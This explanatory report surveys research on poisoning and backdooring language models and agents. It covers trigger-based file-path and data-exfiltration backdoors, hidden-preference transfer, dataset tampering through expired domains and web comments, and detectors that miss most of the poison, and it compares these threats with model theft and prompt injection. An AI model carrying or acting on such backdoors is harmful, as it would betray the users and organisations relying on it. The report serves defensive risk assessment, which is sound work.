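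| File path, worked at least once in 32 tries | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| File path, average single try | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare characters, worked at least once in 32 tries | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare characters, average single try | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The headline success rate of 92.7 per cent is for an attacker who gets 32 tries, which is a reasonable assumption for an agent that many employees use all day. On a single try, the attack worked about half the time.

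Later training on clean data did almost nothing to remove the file-path backdoor. In the largest model, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0 per cent after the first stage of this training and 92.7 per cent after the last. A harmful backdoor can therefore survive this kind of training, which the 2025 experiment left out.

But the attack took far more than 250 documents. At 0.1 per cent, there were about 500,000 short poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues used 250, none of five models ran the command. With 2,500, the highest rate was 1.4 per cent, even with 32 tries. With 50,000, the rate was 0.8 per cent in one model and 20.8 per cent in a smaller one that had trained on less text. They ran each test only once, so the results are too noisy to show where the threshold lies.

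The documents were also much shorter than those in the 2025 experiment, at roughly 200 tokens each, so total length is a fairer comparison. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 experiment, but had hardly any effect. This is good evidence that the figure of 250 documents applies to a simple behaviour and doesn't carry over to a harmful one.

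The effect of model size is less settled. Poisoning worked better on larger models in this experiment, but Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that larger models lost more of the poison's effect in later training. They tried to make models prefer one company to a competitor, such as Boeing to Airbus. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, poison at 0.1 per cent raised the preference by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after training to follow instructions. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect. A slight bias may be easier to train away than a fixed response to a fixed trigger. Neither team tested a model close in size to the leading ones.

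### When the share matters after all

Other studies have looked at fine-tuning, which the bank does itself. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, whether the attack worked still depended largely on the number of poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same result for agents with a backdoor that secretly sends data to an outsider.

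Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found instead that the percentage of poisoned data mattered for a subtler kind of poison. They told one model to admire something, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to ordinary questions. After they removed every answer that referred to the UK, other models trained on the rest still came to favour it. In a similar test with Catholicism, 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, likewise link the loss in a model's general quality to the share of bad data. Poison meant to make a model worse at everything has to counteract the effect of all the clean text, whereas a backdoor only has to change the model's behaviour when the trigger appears.

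Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. None of the lists contained a German word. Another copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users to the training data, the trained copy responded in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael, and still answered everyone else in English.

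Their explanation is that all 5,000 lists contained both the name and the task, so training could not separate the two. The clean lists contained the same task without the name, so the name became the distinguishing feature. The effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. The bank could buy a set of training conversations, test a model trained on that set alone, find nothing wrong, and still create a backdoor by mixing the set with its own chats.

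### How poisoned data reaches a model in service

The bank's assistant already answers customers, but it still takes in data. The most direct way to poison it is through its fine-tuning examples, particularly if the bank downloads some of them or pays outside contractors to write them. A contractor who wanted to plant a backdoor could control both the question and the answer in each example.

Customers have less control over the fine-tuning data, because staff correct the answers in any chats the bank reuses and customers choose only the questions. This makes it harder for a customer to plant a backdoor, which needs the trigger and the unwanted answer together. If the bank stopped correcting answers by hand and kept the chats that customers marked as helpful, a group of customers could write the questions and also choose which answers the next version learned from.

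The bank also depends on the base model's developer, who periodically trains a new version on newer web pages. If the bank moves its assistant to that version, the assistant inherits any poison the developer missed.

Documents that the assistant looks up are different, because they change its answers without changing its weights. If someone alters the bank's policy on overdraft fees in the document store, the assistant may quote the wrong fee a minute later. The hash of the weights still matches, and no test of the model by itself would reveal a problem. The damage is easier to undo, since the bank can correct the document without retraining anything. (Instructions hidden in a document are prompt injection, a separate threat.)

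A wrong document can mislead even a good model. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 outdated documents on questions it had answered correctly without them. The model gave up its correct answer on 74 of 83 medical questions, but only on 12 of 46 about law and 2 of 18 about programming. No attacker had written these documents, so the bank could poison its own assistant by forgetting to delete last year's price list.

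### Getting pages into a web-sized dataset

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) is the standard evidence that outsiders can tamper with the training data of large models. It examines ten popular datasets and describes two weaknesses.

The publishers of some image datasets distribute only a list of web addresses, from which each user downloads the images. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose owners have let them expire. Anyone who buys such a domain can replace the images, and later users of the dataset will download the replacements. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" calculates that $60 could have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million captioned images, though the researchers did not poison any.

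The other weakness is in datasets built from regular snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia. Volunteers usually reverse a malicious edit quickly, but if someone makes the edit just before the snapshot, the dataset keeps the bad version. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues estimated that an attacker could affect up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text this way.

Wikipedia is only a small part of a modern training set, so Graf and colleagues tested whether comments on ordinary websites would get through filtering. They used about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. They replaced existing comments in their own copies of the pages, without posting anything on real sites, and ran the copies through a published filtering process.

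| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The software that extracts the text keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| The page gets through the filters for form, language and quality | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages, most of which have no comments, to get 250 poisoned pages into the data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. However, their planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment were more than 30 times as long. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would be enough, and website owners' spam defences would stop some of them. Poisoning through advertisements didn't work, because the pages that crawlers save don't include the advertisements' text.

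### What has happened outside laboratories

The usual historical example of data poisoning is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day, users had it posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Microsoft said a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness that the company had overlooked. Some of the worst messages came from a function that repeated whatever a user told Tay to say, which requires no learning. Microsoft never explained in detail how Tay learned from its users, so it is unclear how much of the episode was data poisoning. The episode is still a good reason to have a person check user conversations before a model trains on them.

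The Pravda network, a more recent and more deliberate case, consists of roughly 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages and attract few human readers. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year, and suggested in early 2025 that its intended audience might be AI models.

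NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, then tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. In March 2025 it reported that they repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. A study by Alyukov and colleagues in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that August found a much lower rate. The four chatbots it tested repeated disinformation in 5 per cent of answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8 per cent, usually with a warning that the source was doubtful. The references appeared mostly in answers on obscure subjects with few better sources.

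The questions explain some of the difference. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways, one of them imitating a person who wanted help spreading it, so its figure is a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see. More importantly, neither study shows that the network changed any model's weights. Several of the chatbots in NewsGuard's test cited Pravda articles, which suggests they found them by searching the web. If so, the network poisoned the documents a chatbot looks up, and a developer could fix much of the problem by excluding 150 websites from its search results.

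Most of the clear cases from 2026 also involve what a model reads while answering. In February the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that falsely ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim. The same month, Microsoft reported that 31 companies had put hidden instructions behind "summarise with AI" buttons. The instructions told the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, though Microsoft didn't establish how often this worked.

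Some people openly want to poison training data. In January 2026, *The Register* reported on Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to feed corrupted material to AI developers' crawlers. Its effect on any model is unknown.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset in 2023, and there still seems to be no publicly confirmed case of someone planting a backdoor in a commercial model by poisoning such a dataset. A backdoor would stay hidden until somebody used the trigger, so the lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence that attacks haven't happened than it would be for an obvious attack such as ransomware. But for now, the evidence that pretraining backdoors are a risk comes from experiments.

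### What provenance checks and filters miss

A hash can show that a file in a dataset is the one its publisher listed. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues added a hash check to the most popular download tool, which would detect new images served from a bought domain. Like the bank's check on its base model, it misses anything that was wrong from the start, and it also rejects images that a website has harmlessly resized. For snapshots, they suggest random timing, or a delay that gives moderators time to reverse bad edits. This works for Wikipedia but not for an abandoned blog with no moderators.

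Developers could also treat comments separately from the rest of a page, or compare successive copies of the page and distrust recent additions, as Graf and colleagues recommend. Dropping all comments would be safer still, but would lose a lot of useful discussion. The bank can't do any of this for its base model, because the dataset records it receives usually omit the origin of the training data.

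Filters that look for unusual examples can miss poisoned ones that are made to look ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three detectors on a dataset in which about 2 per cent of the examples were poisoned. Most versions of the detectors caught none of them. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 would mean finding every poisoned example and flagging no clean ones. Since it flagged roughly as many examples as were poisoned, it probably caught fewer than four in ten. At those rates, a set of 100,000 examples would still contain more than 1,200 poisoned ones after filtering, which is more than enough for an attack that needs only a few hundred.

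Defenders may fail to stop a poisoning attack even when they know how it works. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences applied to the dataset, and none consistently stopped the attack. In one, they told a language model exactly how the poison worked and what it promoted, and had the model remove suspicious answers. In another, a model reworded every answer. Most of their tests used datasets in which every answer was poisoned, so the results apply best to a buyer who takes a whole dataset from one bad supplier.

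Some developers have a model rewrite web pages to improve their data. When Graf and colleagues did this, the rewriting removed the gibberish type of attack, because a gibberish backdoor depends on exact strings. But it preserved about two-thirds of the false claims, which can keep their meaning when reworded.

### What backdoor tests miss

Ordinary tests of ability don't reveal a backdoor. *PoisonForge* (2026) compared 12 poisoned models with the originals on three standard benchmarks and found an average difference of one percentage point. Some of the poisoned models scored slightly higher.

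A tester who doesn't know the trigger would have to guess it. In *SilentCall*, one trigger is a date in 2026 in the agent's system prompt. If the bank had tested that agent with a date in 2025, the agent would have passed, and its visible answers would have looked normal even after the backdoor became active.

Specialised scanners therefore search for signs of the trigger in the model itself. In a 2026 paper, Microsoft reported that one such scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. This is a good result, but with only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in five. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary.

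One method of finding a backdoor's trigger relies on poisoned models repeating parts of the data that poisoned them. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looks for phrases close to the trigger instead. For a model that responded to the word "DEPLOYMENT", it ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but they would give an investigator a good idea of where to look.

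Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, goes further and reads part of the trigger from the weights without running the model. This worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. But an attacker who knew about the test could train the model to push the trigger down the test's ranking, and Khilar doesn't claim to have solved that problem. Any test of this kind also needs the weights, which the bank has but a commercial API customer doesn't.

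### What clean retraining misses

Further training on clean data has had mixed results. It slowly weakened Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor and removed most of the bias that Graf and colleagues had planted, but Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor survived several stages of it almost intact. A defender who doesn't know which kind of backdoor a model has can't tell whether the clean training has worked.

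Starting again from clean data is more reliable, if someone knows which data to leave out. The bank could go back to its base model, drop the suspicious chats and repeat the fine-tuning fairly cheaply. If the poison is in the base model, only the developer can retrain it, at enormous cost, and the bank would do better to switch to another model.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the more practical defence is to control what the agent may do, because a backdoored agent still has to carry out a particular action. Software can block unknown commands, run the agent in an isolated environment, or ask a person to approve anything risky. These controls work whatever the trigger is, and nobody has to find the poison first. They can't stop a model from giving false answers, because answering needs no special permission. The bank's assistant can look up a balance but can't move money, which already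 limits what a backdoor could do to customers' accounts, but the assistant could still talk a customer into the wrong loan.

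## How theft and poisoning rank against other threats

Threat rankings that put model theft and data poisoning near the top are based largely on practitioners' opinions. One influential source is a set of interviews that Microsoft staff conducted before most companies had used a language model.

### The interviews of 2020

For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations. At each one, they spoke to the developer in charge of machine learning and to whoever was responsible for security, and asked which of 11 listed attacks would affect the organisation most.

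| Attack | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion (reconstructing private training data from a model) | 4 |
| Backdoored model | 4 |
| Membership inference (finding out whether a certain record was in the training data) | 3 |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) | 2 |
| Five others, including supply-chain attacks and flaws in software dependencies | 0 |

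The choices add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations could make only one. The paper's breakdown by industry also adds up to 29, so the researchers may have counted one organisation twice. The discrepancy makes little difference to the result.

How the list divides the attacks matters more. Attackers often plant backdoors by poisoning, and adding the four votes for backdoors to those for poisoning would give poisoning about half the total. Model inversion and membership inference both expose private data, and together they got seven votes, one more than model stealing. Kumar and colleagues wrote that organisations cared most about attacks that could breach privacy. If those two privacy attacks are counted together, model theft ranks third.

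The question was also about harm, not likelihood, so a company could choose poisoning while believing that nobody would ever try it. Nobody could choose phishing or a stolen password, because the list contained only attacks on machine learning. One security analyst volunteered that phishing and malware were the real worry and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Nobody chose software dependencies, which criminals used to reach LiteLLM's users six years later. Prompt injection was not on the list.

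Ten of the 28 organisations were cybersecurity companies, so the sample leaned towards security specialists. It included no startups, and most of the organisations were American or European. Only five claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, so most of the rest were choosing among threats they had just heard described. Kumar and colleagues suspected that poisoning ranked high because people remembered Tay, Microsoft's abusive chatbot, which one financial company did mention.

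Kumar and colleagues wanted to find out what companies lacked, and their interviews are better evidence of that than of how threats rank. Twenty-two of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), a newer interview study inspired by this one, cites similar findings by Boenisch and colleagues. They interviewed 72 people and concluded that practitioners had low awareness of these threats because they put functionality first. The newer study was also designed to test whether people's concern depends on their background in security, machine learning or privacy. If it does, a ranking from 28 organisations depends heavily on whom the researchers interviewed.

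### Three editions of the OWASP list

The most widely used ranking comes from OWASP, a software security non-profit that publishes a list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. For the first edition, OWASP (2023) drew on nearly 500 experts, who proposed 43 threats and voted in several rounds to reduce them to ten. The second edition, labelled 2025, came out in November 2024, and the third in August 2026.

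| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency (a model with more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs) | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Model theft | 10 | Part of "unbounded consumption", 10 | Part of "unbounded consumption", 6 |

Poisoning has dropped one place with each edition of OWASP's list, even though OWASP has widened the entry from training data to models and, most recently, to tampering with fine-tuning. A lower rank doesn't necessarily mean the danger has shrunk. The engineer Advait Patel told ReversingLabs, a security company, that another entry had dropped because everything above it had become more urgent.

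Model theft started in last place on OWASP's top ten list of LLM risks and then lost its own entry. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* lists two ways of copying a model through its API as examples of excessive use, alongside queries that tie up a provider's machines. That entry rose four places in 2026. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a company that sells security testing, OWASP rewrote the entry around attackers who force a victim to pay for expensive computation, so the rise was not due to greater worry about copying.

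Theft ranks so low partly because of the list's intended readers. OWASP writes for people who build applications on language models, and most of them rent the model or download a publicly available one. The 2023 entry covered any unauthorised copying of a proprietary model, including through a break-in. That kind of theft doesn't fit naturally under the current "consumption" entry, so a frontier developer using the list to set priorities could overlook the threat to its weights, which are its most valuable asset.

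### Why prompt injection leads

To poison a model, an attacker has to get data into its training set and wait. Prompt injection needs only text that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the attacker can try again a minute later with different wording.

Prompt injection is also hard to fix because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection, an older attack that slips commands into a database query, by sending the command and the data separately. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that people at first compared the two attacks. He now considers prompt injection unavoidable. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully eliminate the problem.

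The damage a fooled model causes depends on what it can do. OWASP therefore advises developers to assume the model will be fooled and to restrict its permissions, which is also the best available defence against a backdoor. A hospital that limits what its assistant can do gets some protection against both threats, whichever it ranks higher.

### What government guidance puts first

Government agencies seldom rank threats to AI against each other, and they tend to publish guidance on one subject at a time. In May 2025, for example, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published advice on AI data security. It covers three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, in which the world gradually stops resembling the training data. Poisoning is bound to be prominent in a document about data. The American agencies' advisory of September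 2026 covers only distillation.

The agencies never compared poisoning or theft with phishing or prompt injection in these two documents. The documents are therefore evidence that officials take poisoning and theft seriously, but not of how the threats rank. An organisation that reads both documents could still reasonably conclude that governments put poisoning and theft at the top.

### Votes compared with incidents

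For the 2026 edition, OWASP checked its vote against recorded incidents. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. Its software had enough detail to classify 6,639 of them, or 86 per cent. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, because the project leaders did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners.

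Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. OWASP attributes this to security teams working hard to stop it, so few clean cases reach a public database.

OWASP's argument may be right, but other explanations fit the low count of prompt injection cases equally well. Prompt injection might be rarer than people think, or the databases might record it under its result, such as leaked data. The same argument could explain why so few people have stolen frontier developers' weights, since those developers spend heavily on protecting them. It works less well for poisoning, because defences against poisoning are weak. If there are few recorded cases, either few people attempt it or few victims notice.

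OWASP presumably averaged each risk's underlying scores in the vote and the incident record, rather than its positions in them. If it had averaged positions, with weights of 0.75 for the vote and 0.25 for the record, prompt injection, first in the vote and eleventh at best in the record, would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Disclosure of sensitive information, apparently second on both, would score 2 and take first place. Averaging the underlying scores would allow a large lead in the vote to outweigh a poor position in the record.

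"Incidents" is a loose term for these records, because a vulnerability database lists reported flaws whether or not an attacker used them. Such databases are also better suited to software faults than to backdoors in weights. If someone plants a false claim and a chatbot repeats it, the case could be classified as misinformation rather than poisoning, and misinformation ranked near the top of the incident record but near the bottom of the vote. A company whose weights are stolen may not disclose the theft. The record could therefore understate both poisoning and theft, and neither Invicti nor ReversingLabs gives a count for either in its account of the data.

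### The 500 attacks

Krawczyk and colleagues write that an analysis of 500 attacks on AI found 53.6 per cent aimed at the model, 35.2 per cent at the data and 11.2 per cent at deployment. Attacks on the model or the data therefore made up almost nine-tenths of the total, but these figures don't show how many were model theft or data poisoning.

Krawczyk and colleagues took the figures from a 2025 paper by Olutimehin and colleagues, who used what they called the "MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset". The percentages correspond to 268, 176 and 56 attacks, or 500 in total. But ATLAS contained only 33 case studies in September 2025, and some of those were exercises by researchers. An earlier study that Krawczyk and colleagues also cite found 89 attack scenarios across ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. The 500 attacks therefore can't all be ATLAS case studies. Someone may have built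 a separate dataset and labelled its entries with ATLAS categories, but the survey doesn't explain who collected the attacks or whether they happened outside a laboratory.

Even if the dataset were sound, the split would not show how theft and poisoning rank against other threats, because an attack "on the model" could be theft or an altered photograph that fools an image classifier. The percentages are not a reliable basis for setting priorities while the source of the 500 attacks is unclear.

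### How common ordinary intrusion is

Figures for ordinary break-ins are much better. Verizon, the American telecoms company, collected 12,195 confirmed breaches from investigators, police and other contributors for its 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report*. In 22 per cent of the breaches not caused by employees' mistakes or misuse, attackers got in with stolen credentials, the most common route. The cases are not a random sample, and they include only breaches that somebody discovered.

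IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) studied 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. Of these, 13 per cent, or about 78, reported a breach that involved an AI model or application, and 97 per cent of that group lacked proper access controls for their AI systems. The study left out organisations without a breach, so the 13 per cent doesn't show how often AI systems are attacked. The 97 per cent figure suggests that many victims had left out basic protections that have little to do with machine learning.

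The public record of model theft and poisoning is thin by comparison, with two well-known leaks of weights and no confirmed backdoor planted through web data. Distillation is better documented, though nobody has published a reliable estimate of what it cost the developers.

### Four things a ranking has to weigh

To rank a threat, a defender needs to know how often it occurs, how large the loss would be, how soon anyone would notice, and whether anyone could undo the damage.

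The bank can estimate the effect of late discovery. Besides its assistant, it has a fraud detector trained on its own payment records, where customers or staff have marked some payments as fraudulent. A gang could send many small payments between accounts it controls, in a pattern that nobody reports, until the detector learns to treat the pattern as normal. Suppose the gang then gets $20,000 a day past the detector. The bank loses $200,000 if it notices after 10 days and $6 million if it notices after 300.

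Poisoning scores badly on detection. Repair varies more, since the bank can retrain its own fraud detector but not a poisoned base model.

Weight theft is the hardest to undo, because a developer may have no way to retrieve the copied file even if it notices the theft within hours. A victim of credential theft can cancel the key, but the thief keeps anything already copied. The harm from prompt injection varies most, from a rude but harmless answer to a payment that nobody can reverse.

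### The same threats in three organisations

A common way to combine these factors is to multiply the chance that something happens in a year by the loss if it does. The result is the expected yearly loss, which is the organisation's average loss if the same year were repeated many times.

The table compares a frontier developer, the bank and a hospital that rents a language model to summarise letters from other doctors. All the figures are invented. The losses allow for late discovery and permanent damage. "Model theft" means copying the weights by any route. "Stolen credentials" covers only the other harm a thief could do with a password or key, so that no loss appears twice.

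| Threat | Frontier developer | Bank with its own fraud model | Hospital that rents a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | 2% × $2 billion = $40 million | 1% × $5 million = $50,000 | No model of its own to lose |
| Data poisoning | 1% × $1 billion = $10 million | 5% × $6 million = $300,000 | 0.5% × $4 million = $20,000 |
| Prompt injection | 50% × $10 million = $5 million | 20% × $500,000 = $100,000 | 15% × $2 million = $300,000 |
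| Stolen credentials | 20% × $100 million = $20 million | 10% × $15 million = $1.5 million | 15% × $10 million = $1.5 million |

Theft ranks first among the threats to the developer and last among those to the bank. A thief with a copy of the bank's fraud detector could privately test payments against it until some got through. This is a real danger, but the bank can make the copy less useful by retraining the detector. If someone stole the hospital's model, the loss would fall on its supplier rather than the hospital.

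Poisoning comes second for the bank, since criminals can influence the payments the fraud detector learns from. It is a minor threat to the hospital, which doesn't train anything and relies on its supplier to guard against poisoning. Prompt injection comes last for the developer, even though it is the most likely of the four. At the bank, it can affect only the assistant, because the fraud detector reads payment data and doesn't follow written instructions. The hospital's model reads letters from outside all day, and any of them could contain hidden instructions.

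Some of these rankings are much more certain than others. If the chance of theft from the developer were 0.5 per cent instead of 2 per cent, the expected loss would fall from $40 million to $10 million, half the figure for credentials. No one knows which number is closer to the truth. At the hospital, prompt injection would need a yearly chance of 75 per cent to match stolen credentials.

That order could reverse if the hospital let its model send records and change appointments. A successful injection might then cost $12 million instead of $2 million. The expected loss would rise to $1.8 million, more than for credentials, even if attackers were no more active. This supports OWASP's decision to move excessive agency up to third place.

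Expected loss has two weaknesses as a way to rank threats. A 2 per cent chance of losing $2 billion has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $40 million, although the first could ruin a company that would survive the second. Expected loss also counts only the organisation's own losses. If criminals used a stolen frontier model to attack hospitals, most of the harm would fall on people whose losses the developer's estimate leaves out. Governments therefore have reason to rank weight theft higher than a developer would if it counted only its own losses.

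### Whether the high rank is deserved

People who rank theft high point out that a copied model cannot be recalled. With most threats, a company can learn from small incidents and improve its defences as they become more common. A frontier developer may not be able to do this with theft, because the first successful theft could take its best model. If so, the lack of confirmed thefts is a poor reason to delay stronger defences.

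The argument that a stolen model can't be recalled is strong for a handful of companies. It is weaker for everyone else, partly because other stolen data, such as medical records, can't be recalled either. A hospital has more reason to worry about its patient files first, because a diagnosis stays sensitive for the patient's whole life, while a model loses much of its value once a better one is free to download.

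Poisoning, too, may be more common than the few known cases suggest, because a backdoor can stay hidden. Experiments in which 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor make this worry more credible. But the possibility of hidden cases doesn't show how likely poisoning is, and the same argument could be made for any threat that nobody can see.

The absence of confirmed cases is moderate evidence against widespread use of backdoors, but hardly any evidence against one or two being in use. An attacker has to use a backdoor to profit from it, and each use risks discovery. Suppose each backdoor in use has a 20 per cent chance of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none of them would be about 11 per cent if ten were in use (0.8^10) and 64 per cent if two were. The 20 per cent is a guess, and a lower figure would make the absence of cases weaker evidence. None of this applies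 to backdoors that nobody has used yet.

Sceptics reply that defenders should deal with ordinary intrusion, which happens every week. It is fair to compare intrusion with poisoning and the bank's other threats in this way, but intrusion and weight theft are partly the same threat, because an attacker can use a stolen credential to take the weights. Most of RAND's 38 routes to a model's weights are ordinary intrusions, so a developer that protects its passwords is already defending its weights. The hospital doesn't need measures that protect only the weights, such as hardware limits on outgoing data, but how much more a developer should spend on them is an open question.

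Ordinary security measures protect less against poisoning than against theft. Two-factor login does not stop a stranger from publishing web pages, or a gang from making small payments through accounts it opened legally. An organisation that trains on data from outsiders therefore needs some separate protection, even if poisoning is not its largest risk.

How much a bank should spend on a protection depends on how much loss it would prevent. Suppose the bank has three proposals. A better login system costs $200,000 a year and halves the expected loss from stolen credentials, saving $750,000. A filter for suspicious training data, the only one of the three that a supplier would be likely to sell as protection against data poisoning, also costs $200,000 but catches only a fifth of poisoning attempts, saving $60,000. A monthly review of fraud that the detector missed costs $100,000 and shortens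 the time to discover poisoning from 300 days to 30. This cuts the loss from a poisoned detector from $6 million to $600,000. The expected yearly loss then falls from $300,000 to $30,000, saving $270,000. The bank should buy the login system and the review, which save more than they cost, and turn down the filter, which doesn't.
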